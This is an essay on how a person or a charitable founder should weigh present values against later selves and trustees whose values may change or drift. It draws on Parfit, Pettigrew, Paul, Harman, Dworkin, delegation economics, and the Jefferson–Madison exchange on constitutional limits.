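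If weights depend on closeness to the present self, they will shift as the nobleman ages. Suppose he always gives 0.6 to his current self and 0.4 to the other. When young, he will favour giving the land away, by 6.8 to 4, and in middle age he will favour keeping it, by 6 to 5.2. Averaging therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between his two selves. Fixed equal weights would, but Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires them, partly because a person who had to use them might feel alienated from her own decisions.

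Equal weights would also make it too easy to give up one's values. Suppose someone in an oppressive society can either work for reform or train herself to approve of things as they are. Reform would be worth 4 to her past, present and future selves. Oppression is worth 2 to her past and present selves, but would be worth 9 to a future self who approved of it. With equal weights, reform averages 4 and learning to approve averages 4.3, so she should learn to approve. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and calls the problem the Stoic objection, after the Stoics' advice to adapt one's desires to the world.

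His remedy is to give less weight to later selves the further their relevant values are from the person's present ones. In his example, Fernando can make a binding commitment now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. The more strongly the older Fernando objects, the further his values are from the present ones and the less he counts, so Fernando should make the commitment. This seems reasonable if his values will merely drift. But the rule discounts later selves for disagreeing, whether or not they have learned something. A slaveholder who followed it would give very little weight to a later self who had come to see that slavery was wrong.

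Averaging also needs a common scale for different selves, just as maximising expected choiceworthiness needs one for different theories. If the older nobleman's numbers were twice as large, the deciding weight would fall from 0.56 to 0.38. Pettigrew concludes that none of the standard methods for comparing different people's utilities works for different selves, but he thinks a closely related method does. He also concedes that the verdict can depend on how finely a person describes the possible outcomes, and he recommends a description that includes everything any of her selves will ever care about. Such a description is hard to give when her later self may care about things that have never occurred to her.

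### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A person who expects her values to change also has to decide how to plan. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people who make the best plan they can and later abandon it because their preferences have shifted. Later writers distinguish naive choosers, who ignore the coming shift, from sophisticated ones, who predict it and plan around it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third kind, resolute choosers, who carry out a plan because they adopted it, even if they would otherwise prefer something else.

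The nobleman could do any of these. Suppose the document had to fix the terms of the gift years ahead, which would reduce the gift's value from 10 to 8 for the young man and from 2 to 1 for the older man.

| How he chooses | What he does when young | What happens to the land | Worth to the young man | Worth to the older man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | Plans to give it away later | He keeps it | 0 | 10 |
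| Sophisticatedly | Signs the document | It goes to the peasants on fixed terms | 8 | 1 |
| Resolutely | Resolves to give it away later | He gives it away on better terms | 10 | 2 |

Parfit's nobleman is a sophisticated chooser. Both the young man and the older man would prefer the resolute outcome to the one he gets, which is the main attraction of resolute choice. But once the older man is free to choose, he prefers keeping the land to either outcome, and it is hard to see why he should act on a resolution based on ideals he has rejected. Parfit mentions the view that a person can commit only his present self, much as he cannot commit other people.

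Resolution makes more sense as a defence against temptation. Pettigrew rejects the view, often held by economists, that temptation is a brief change of preferences. He thinks someone who takes another chocolate against her better judgement still values her health more than the pleasure, but fails to act on her values. If he is right, a resolution helps her do what she wants all along. The middle-aged nobleman, by contrast, has no lasting commitment to giving away the land.

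Signing the document also prevents him from acting on anything he learns. Suppose he is sure he will change his mind, and p is the probability that he will do so because he has learned the gift would be a mistake. If he changes his mind for that reason, keeping the land is worth 10 by the standards he would accept on reflection, and giving it away is worth nothing. Signing is then worth 8 × (1 − p) and staying free is worth 10p, so he should sign only if p is below about 0.44. A young man certain of his socialism will put p close to zero, though he may be overconfident.

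### Values that a person cannot imagine

So far the nobleman has known roughly what his older self will want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices make this impossible to know in advance. She calls an experience transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it, or if it changes what a person values. Having a child may do both. A woman who has never had a child may be unable to assign a value to being a parent, which decision theory requires her to do to compare it with staying childless.

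Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is beyond imagining, and argues that even if it were, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others say about its value. Pettigrew thinks she can treat her future utilities as another uncertainty. If 60 per cent of people like her come to value parenthood at 9 and the rest at 2, she can use the average of 6.2. Paul objects that someone who chose from such statistics would not be choosing authentically. That may be a drawback for a person deciding how to live, but it seems a weak reason for a principal to ignore good evidence when the decision mostly affects others.

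A principal can use testimony this way only if she knows how far to trust it, and people who have had the experience may be poor judges. Harman considers the objection that parents will be influenced by being glad their own children exist.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) gives the example of working on a paper instead of going to a film, where the reasoning seems good. But a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby now. She would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited, yet it seems she should wait.

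Harman suggests that the reasoning may depend on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, a version of van Fraassen's Reflection principle for preferences. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and will then be in no worse position to judge it. The girl's later gladness could meet these conditions, since it is reasonable to love one's child and no misleading evidence is involved. However, she would also be glad if she waited and had a different child. If later gladness were enough to show what she should do, it would show both that she should wait and that she should not.

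Her later approval is weak evidence that she chose well, because the choice itself creates the approval. Approval is good evidence only if she would probably not approve after a bad choice. Suppose she has a 95 per cent chance of being glad she had a child now if that is the right choice, and a 90 per cent chance if it is the wrong one. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is right, learning that she would be glad should raise this only to 0.51.

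Pettigrew explains the mistake differently. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would love either child equally, so her later utilities do not favour either choice, but her present ones favour waiting. Reasoning from later gladness ignores her present utilities. It also relies on how she would rank the two outcomes after making one choice, when it should compare how highly she would value each outcome if she had chosen it.

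The same difficulty arises when one person changes another's values. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a test that allows a government to nudge citizens towards a choice if the citizens themselves would judge the nudge legitimate. Paul and Sunstein worry that people may approve afterwards only because the nudge led them to an experience that changed their values. Similarly, a principal shouldn't be much reassured by knowing that her later self will approve of her decision.

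### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families face a version of the nobleman's problem when a patient with dementia has left instructions about her treatment. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts a case that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made famous. A medical student met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo now needs treatment to survive, but that before she became ill she signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia, because such a life would lack things she thought essential, including self-awareness.

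Dworkin thinks the directive should have authority. For him, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives according to their own convictions. Margo can no longer form or revise such convictions, so her last considered view stands. This argument requires the woman who signed and the patient to be the same person, because otherwise she would be ordering others to let somebody else die. Dworkin argues in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that they are the same person.

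The nobleman's wife uses the idea of successive selves to uphold the earlier self's wishes, while Dworkin's critics can use it to set those wishes aside. This difference is less puzzling if the earlier self's authority depends on who bears the consequences. The nobleman's decision mainly affects the peasants, but Margo's directive affects the patient, who would lose a life she enjoys.

In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons for limiting directives: people face barriers to making an informed choice, they are poor at predicting their quality of life with dementia, and following the directive may harm the patient. The second reason fits the evidence that people misjudge how they will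 change. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society's duties to protect people with disabilities also justify limits.

The general theories do not settle Margo's case. Bykvist's view seems to favour treatment, since she enjoys the life she is leading. Pettigrew's weights depend on who sets them. The healthy woman would give little weight to the patient, who shares few of her memories or values, but the patient would have the same reason to give little weight to the healthy woman. Since the patient cannot set any weights, her doctors or family would have to choose whose perspective to start from.

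Margo's happiness is not moral learning either. She has not discovered that self-awareness is unimportant, because she can no longer consider the question. But her happiness is evidence about what her life is like now, and a healthy woman who had refused treatment because she expected to be miserable would have reason to change her directive. If she had known she would be happy and refused treatment anyway, the evidence would not undermine her reasons. Dworkin's argument is strongest in that case, although doctors who followed it would still be letting a contented patient die for the sake of values she no longer has.

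### What carries over to other people

Brian Hedden rejects, at least where rationality is concerned, most people's assumption that their later selves have a claim on them that other people lack. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that a person at one moment is related to herself at another much as she is related to someone else. In *Reasons without Persons*, he adds that how she is at other times plays no special role in what rationality requires of her now.

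Hedden's view can still explain what is wrong with some people who never stick to anything. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Reasons without Persons* discusses Carrie, who wants a degree but keeps changing her course of study. The natural criticism is that her attitudes are not stable enough over time, but Hedden can instead criticise her at each moment for wanting the degree without settling on the means to get it. The middle-aged nobleman, by contrast, no longer wants the peasants to have the land, so his desires at that moment need not conflict. On Hedden's view, his old resolution does not make it irrational for him to keep the estate.

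Hedden still thinks people should defer to anyone who is perfectly rational and has more evidence than they do. A later self may often have more evidence, but so may a trustee. A founder should therefore judge both by whether learning their views would change her own.

Other claims of a later self do not apply as easily to trustees. The founder's future self may have to live with the outcome, which gives it a claim even if it has learned nothing. Trustees who choose between poverty relief and better conditions for hens will not live with either result. The founder might include her own later wish for a quieter life in an average, but she has no reason to include the trustees' desire for yachts. The people and animals the money would help have a claim to consideration because the decision would affect them, but not necessarily a claim to decide.

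Two of the three ways of planning, naive and sophisticated choice, apply to other people with little change. A naive founder would assume that her trustees will share her values, and a sophisticated one would predict what they will want and plan around it. Resolute choice is different because a founder cannot be resolute on her trustees' behalf. They may follow her plan, but if they never shared it, they will need some other reason to do so, such as a promise or a legal duty.

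## Limiting what later decision-makers may do

A founder can use the deed of her fund to place legal duties on her trustees. The deed could name the project they must pay for, which would leave them nothing to decide, or it could let them spend the money on anything. The founder can also hand over only part of the decision, so that her trustees can use what they learn but can't do everything they might come to want.

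### The best cap on a biased agent

Economists' standard model of this problem goes back to work by Bengt Holmström in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) describe a principal who faces an informed but biased agent and cannot pay him according to what he does. She can only fix a set of permitted decisions and let him choose from it.

Suppose the fund will have $2 million a year to spend. The founder is sure that the right amount for hens, θ (in millions of dollars), is between 0 and 1, and she thinks every amount in that range equally likely. The trustees will learn θ but will want to spend θ + b, where b is their bias towards hens. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from θ, so large mistakes are much worse than small ones.

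If she decides now, without knowing θ, she should choose 0.5, and her expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. If she leaves the trustees free, they always miss θ by b, so the loss is b². Leaving them free is therefore better only if b is below the square root of 1/12, about 0.289.

She can also let them choose any amount up to a cap c. When θ is below c − b, they spend what they want and miss by b. When θ is higher, they spend exactly c. The expected cost is

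b² × (c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] ÷ 3

This is lowest when (1 − c)² = b², so the best cap is 1 − b, and the average squared error is then b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is $800,000. It limits the trustees only when the right amount is above $600,000. The right amount in those cases averages $800,000, which is what the founder would choose if she knew only that it was above $600,000.

| Bias b | Cost of deciding now | Cost with free trustees | Best cap | Cost with the best cap |
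|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

If the founder can cap what later decision-makers may do, delegating is better than deciding now for any bias below 0.5. At a bias of 0.3, she should delegate if she can set a cap, but keep the decision if her only alternative is to give it away entirely.

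She may not know which way her trustees will lean. If the bias is 0.2 in one direction or the other, she can require them to spend at least $200,000 and at most $800,000 on hens. The loss is still 0.029 in either case, because the minimum never constrains trustees who lean towards hens and the maximum never constrains those who lean against them. If the trustees share her values, the two limits together cause a loss of only about 0.005.

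Alonso and Matouschek find that permitting any amount within a range is best when the principal's and agent's preferences are similar enough. But Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that the principal may do better to offer just two options if the agent's bias changes sharply with the facts. For example, trustees who would treat any small sign of suffering in hens as a reason to spend the whole budget might be easier to manage if they could choose only between a small grant and a large one.

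The model also simplifies what trustees do. Most of this literature, as Kleiner points out in *Optimal delegation*, concerns a single decision on a single scale. A cap on spending for hens doesn't limit how trustees spend the rest of the money. Someone also has to enforce the cap. In *Relational Delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek study a principal who outlives a series of agents, and find that threshold rules are best for almost all distributions when biases are small. A founder's board, however, will outlive her, so she has to rely on a court or regulator to hold the trustees to her limits.

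### Drift that the founder cannot predict

A founder who looks fifty years ahead cannot know her trustees' bias, and she should not expect them to learn everything either. Let V be the variance of her credences about the right amount, which measures how unsure she is about her values. Suppose the trustees' learning removes a share r of that uncertainty, so that (1 − r)V remains. Their values also drift by an amount that is unrelated to what they learn, with mean m and variance s². The average square of the drift is m² + s², and since the drift is independent of the remaining error, the two costs add up:

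Cost of deciding now = V

Cost of delegating = (1 − r)V + m² + s²

The founder should therefore leave the trustees free when rV is greater than m² + s². If she is certain of her values, V is zero, so she gains nothing by leaving them free.

In the hen example, V is 0.083, so rV is 0.05 if the trustees resolve 60 per cent of her uncertainty. Suppose she expects them to drift towards hens by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then m² + s² is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325, which is less than rV, so she should delegate. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the sum is 0.0725, which is more than rV, so she should decide now or impose limits.

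Drift counts against delegating even if it has no average direction. If a founder thinks her trustees are as likely to become too fond of hens as too indifferent to them, m is zero but s² is still positive. She also can't easily correct for a predictable drift, because if her deed said to subtract 0.1 from the amount the trustees recommend, they would recommend 0.1 more.

She can reduce s² by choosing trustees who are unlikely to drift together. If five trustees drift independently and the board spends the average of what they want, the variance falls from 0.0625 to 0.0125. Adding the 0.01 for average drift gives 0.0225, so delegation is worthwhile again. Averaging would help much less if the trustees were alike in age and profession.

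The criterion also applies to how long the trustees should wait before deciding. Suppose that each year they resolve 3 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, while the variance of their drift grows by 0.001. They learn less each year as the uncertainty shrinks, but drift keeps accumulating. The founder gains most if the trustees decide after about 30 years. If they wait more than about 75 years, she would have done better to decide at the start, so she has a reason to set a deadline.

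### Commitment against flexibility

People face a similar trade-off when they plan for themselves. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study someone deciding how much to save. She wants to keep her options open because she expects to learn more about her needs before she spends, but she also wants to limit them because she expects temptation. They ask which of the options within her budget she should leave open. They show that this problem has the same structure as a principal's problem with an agent, with her present self as the principal and her later self, who will spend the money, as the agent.

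They find that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. An example suggests why. Suppose a woman's real needs next month will be between £1,000 and £2,000, and temptation will make her want to spend £200 more than she needs. If she wants to spend £2,100, some of that must be temptation, so a rule against spending more than £2,000 can't stop her from meeting a real need. On the assumptions of the hen example, a limit of £1,800 is better still. It will sometimes leave her short, but the good it does by preventing overspending outweighs that harm.

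A founder can likewise begin by forbidding choices that no moral view she takes seriously would support, such as large payments to the trustees themselves. As far as she can foresee, she gives up no moral learning by doing so. Any tighter limit risks blocking a decision she would have accepted on reflection.

Limits can allow exceptions. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two results in the original paper and shows that the best plan can include "money burning", a pure waste of money. The plan might let the saver spend more if she also loses some money. This can be worthwhile because she will accept the loss only when her need is great enough. Similarly, the founder could let her trustees exceed the cap if they first paid for a long independent inquiry. Trustees with strong evidence would probably accept this condition, but so would fanatical trustees.

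Economists have applied the same reasoning to people who bind others. An earlier version of the savings paper by Amador and colleagues mentions a paternalistic planner who sets a minimum period of schooling. Halac and Yared study governments biased towards spending now. A fiscal rule restrains them, but no rule can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In these models the planner knows what a good decision would be in each situation, and counts any departure from it as bias. A founder who is unsure of her values can't count every departure from her present view as bias, because some would be corrections.

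### Supermajorities and delays

Constitutions mostly make change harder instead of forbidding it. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) gives examples of both. Amending Brazil's 1988 constitution requires three-fifths of legislators to approve in two consecutive votes, and amending the United States Constitution requires three-quarters of the states to agree. Bolivia's 1828 constitution, however, allowed no amendments for ten years.

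A supermajority rule protects whatever the existing rule is. Suppose the founder's deed tells five trustees to fund Project X unless enough of them vote for something else. If Project Y is right, each trustee has an 85 per cent chance of seeing it. Each also has a 20 per cent chance of having drifted into supporting some third project that the founder would reject on reflection. If the trustees learn and drift independently, the results are as follows:

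| Votes needed out of five | Chance that the bad project passes | Chance that the right change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 44% |

Requiring a fourth vote removes most of the danger, with a moderate downside. A fifth removes little more and blocks the right change more often than not. But if the trustees' values all shift together, the bad project has a 20 per cent chance of passing under any of these rules.

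Delays guard against changes of mind that don't last. In Kiley and Vaisey's abortion example, 43 per cent of the people who changed their answer had changed it back by the next interview. A board that had to vote twice, two years apart, would catch some of these temporary changes but not lasting drift, since the trustees would still hold their new values at the second vote. A delay can also lead to a large loss if an opportunity disappears between the votes.

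### Laws that expire

A supermajority rule protects an existing arrangement, whereas a sunset clause ends it unless people act to keep it. Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, that every law should expire in this way. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", who may use it and take its produce but do not own it for ever, and that the dead have no rights over it. He reasoned that if a man could leave his debts to whoever occupied his land after him, he could consume the produce of several generations in his own lifetime. Jefferson held that no individual has a natural right to do this, and that a generation has no more rights than its members.

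Jefferson used the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to work out how long a generation lasts. He found that half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so the majority that made a law is gone after about nineteen years. He concluded that debts, laws and constitutions all lapse at that point, and that enforcing them longer is an act of force and not of right.

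Jefferson thought the power to repeal inherited laws would leave each generation free enough only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct the majority, so a bad law can survive even when most people want it gone. He applied his principle to endowments too. A legislature could let people give land in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges, but its permission lasted only for its own time.

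Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* in February 1790. He thought a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would create new factions. If a renewal failed, there might be no government at all. Property rights would also depend on a vote every nineteen years, so property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. Jefferson had pointed out that obstacles in the legislature can prevent the repeal of a bad law, and Madison replied that they can also prevent the renewal of a good one.

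Madison also disputed the principle that the earth belongs to the living. He argued that the living may own the earth in its natural state, but they owe something for the improvements that the dead made. Some debts benefit the unborn as well as the living, such as those that pay for repelling an invasion. Madison also thought that a generation could consent to an inherited law tacitly, by not objecting to it. Without tacit consent, he argued, nobody born into a society would be bound even by majority rule, since they never expressly agreed to it.

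The argument from tacit consent is weakest in the cases that worried Jefferson, where people object but cannot get a repeal passed. Madison's practical objections are strong against letting all property law expire, but much weaker against a sunset clause in a single deed. If the founder's instruction to favour Project X lapsed after nineteen years unless the trustees renewed it, the trustees would have to decide for themselves, but the fund would not fall into anarchy. Madison also said he would welcome Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on a generation that wanted to burden its successors unjustly.

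### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions end early even without a sunset clause. Elkins and colleagues identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They estimate that half last no more than 18 years and that only 19 per cent last 50. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, they put the predicted life expectancy at 19 years and remark in its *Conclusion* that Jefferson's figure was uncannily close. Lifespans vary widely by region. Jones, a legal scholar, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America and found that they lasted 43 years on average.

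Elkins and colleagues explain the deaths of these constitutions mainly by the ambitions of presidents and other executives. A leader who wants to exceed a constitutional limit can obey it, change it by the approved procedure, or overthrow the constitution. Getúlio Vargas could not stand for re-election under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got amendments that let them run again, and the constitutions survived. Mexico's presidents have kept to a single term since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute to the constitution's great legitimacy.

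They estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. Replacing a constitution also changes more of its content than amending it does. Across 92 features of the texts, a new constitution has a correlation of 0.53 with the one it replaces, while an amended constitution has a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier version. A founder who sets very strict limits may therefore preserve less of what she wanted than one who lets her successors amend them.

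This evidence may partly reflect calm politics, which could lead countries both to choose flexible rules and to keep their constitutions. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014), two of the three researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, report that what they call amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than formal amendment rules do. They measure this culture by how often a country has amended its constitutions. For a founder, this would make her board's habits at least as important as the wording of her deed. Endurance is also not always good. Elkins and colleagues associate it with wealth and democracy, but they also found some signs that replacing a constitution periodically brings real benefits.

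### Binding oneself and binding others

Defenders of constitutional limits often compare a nation to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. The idea of a ruler bound by earlier laws is old. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes Spinoza's remark that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws.

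The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), rejected the comparison between constitutional limits and Ulysses's order to be tied to the mast. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out Waldron's objections. Ulysses is one man, calm when he gives the order and mad when he hears the song, so his earlier judgement is clearly the better one. A constitution's framers and a later majority that disagrees with them are different people, who may both be sane and disagree in good faith, and the framers have no special claim to express what the nation really thinks. Ulysses also gives his crew exact instructions, while a constitution gives judges abstract principles that they must interpret. Waldron accepts that nations sometimes panic, but argues that panics pass, so a delay would be enough.

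Elster came to share some of these doubts. In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (2006), he asks whether legislatures that write constitutions are binding themselves or binding others to gain more freedom of their own. The political theorist Stephen Holmes, whose *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* was Waldron's main target, also thinks the Ulysses analogy fails. He notes in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* that Ulysses could give orders before he was tied up, but a people cannot decide anything together until it has rules for deciding. Holmes therefore defends constitutional rules because they let later generations act at all, and for that purpose the rules have to be hard to change.

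Waldron replies that agreeing on a procedure is different from ruling out particular decisions. Kis thinks this distinction is too sharp, because some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions. People who choose the better procedure also rule out some decisions that a worse one would have allowed, and they have good reason to do so even if nobody ever loses their mind. Waldron accepts elected legislatures, but Kis adds that Waldron's objections would count equally against them, because representatives are a small group who use their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens.

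Kis's argument supports limits on how a founder's trustees decide more than limits on what they decide. She can have good reason to think that a board will judge better if it hears from both economists and animal scientists, but she has much weaker reason to think that her own answer today is better than the one the board will reach. She also can't claim to be binding only herself. Her trustees know the terms when they accept the post and can refuse it, unlike later citizens, who don't choose the constitution they are born under. But the poor and the hens have no say in her deed.

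### Endowments that outlive their founders

A court can sometimes change a founder's purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, a court does this only when the purpose has become impossible or impractical, and it chooses a new purpose close to the original. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. By the time the court decided the case in 1867, slavery had been abolished, and the court directed the money towards educating people who had been freed.

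The doctrine helps much less when the original purpose is still possible but others would be better. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help people in Marin County, a rich part of California. The foundation that managed it later asked to spend some of the money elsewhere, arguing that it would do more good there, but a court refused in 1986. English law is more flexible. Courts and regulators can also change a purpose that is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money, though they must still consider the spirit of the gift. Courts therefore protect a founder more from changes in the world than from mistakes in her values. If she wants her trustees to correct such mistakes, she has to give them that power in the deed, as Carnegie did.

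The economist Philip Trammell has made an influential case for keeping a charitable fund invested for a long time. Most people would rather have things sooner, so investors earn a return for waiting. A donor who cares as much about people in fifty years as about people today earns this return without sacrificing anything. Trammell argues that she should keep investing as long as her returns more than make up for the rising cost of doing good and the risk that the fund will be lost or diverted from its purpose.

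Suppose the fund earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its purpose for good. After fifty years, each dollar has grown to 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5 dollars. The chance that the fund still serves its purpose is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. The expected amount that serves the purpose is

11.5 × 0.364 ≈ 4.2

times the original gift. By this calculation, waiting pays as long as the yearly risk of losing the purpose is below about 4.8 per cent.

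Despite this average, there is a 64 per cent chance that the intended purpose gets nothing. The average also leaves out the effects of the money that then goes to other purposes, which on average comes to 7.3 times the original gift. If each of those dollars did a little more than half as much harm as a dollar spent on the intended purpose does good, the expected benefit would disappear.

The calculation also assumes that a dollar will do as much good in fifty years as it does now. If the cost of achieving the same good rises by 3 per cent a year, perhaps because the cheapest opportunities are funded first, then 4.2 falls to about 0.95, which is slightly worse than giving at once. Fees of 1 per cent a year would cut 4.2 to 2.6 even if the cost of achieving the same good did not rise. American law also requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year,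 so a foundation with a 5 per cent return would not grow.

The calculation omits a large benefit, the chance that the trustees learn some other purpose is better. It counts money that leaves the founder's purpose as lost even if the trustees had good reasons to move it. A founder who is unsure about her values should therefore include only the risk of drift in the 2 per cent.

### Which mistakes the limits prevent

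A limit can fail the founder by letting her trustees act on values that have drifted, or by stopping them from acting on something they have learned. Most limits reduce one of these risks and increase the other:

| Limit | What it guards against | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cap or floor | A bias carried to extremes | The founder's error about how extreme the right answer could be |
| Supermajority | Drift in a bare majority | Inaction after most trustees have learned |
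| Delay | Panics and passing enthusiasms | Missed opportunities |
| Sunset clause | The founder's mistakes surviving through inertia | The loss of a good rule through deadlock |
| Unamendable clause | Lasting drift that all trustees share | Lock-in of the founder's mistakes |
| Choice of trustees | Drift that no rule foresaw | Shared blind spots, if she picks people like herself |

Unamendable clauses carry the greatest danger of lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls outcomes and nobody can revise it. In March 1861, the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. If it had taken effect and held, later generations could not lawfully have ended slavery by amendment, whatever they had come to believe. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that none of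 the Constitution's current rules is unamendable, which also leaves every right in it open to repeal.

An unamendable clause is easier to defend if it forbids only what nearly every moral view condemns. On the founder's original figures, trustees with a 10 per cent chance of abandoning her concerns and doing harm are worth 8.5 − 1.85 = 6.65. A clause that reliably stopped the harm, so that bad trustees could only waste the money, would raise this to 7.65. But the clause might also forbid the right project because of a mistake the founder cannot see. If such a mistake would leave good trustees unable to achieve anything, the clause is worth having only when the chance of one is below about 13 per cent. An instruction to fund Project X for ever would fail that test because she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that X is the wrong project.

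She can also limit how much the trustees do at once. The deed might let them fund any cause but forbid them to spend more than a tenth of the money in a year or to take away their successors' power to change course. Trustees whose values had drifted could still do a good deal of damage, but a later board could stop it. The trustees could also act on what they had learned without waiting for a court. The spending limit would make them too slow if something urgent needed all the money, so the founder might let them exceed it when four out of five agree.
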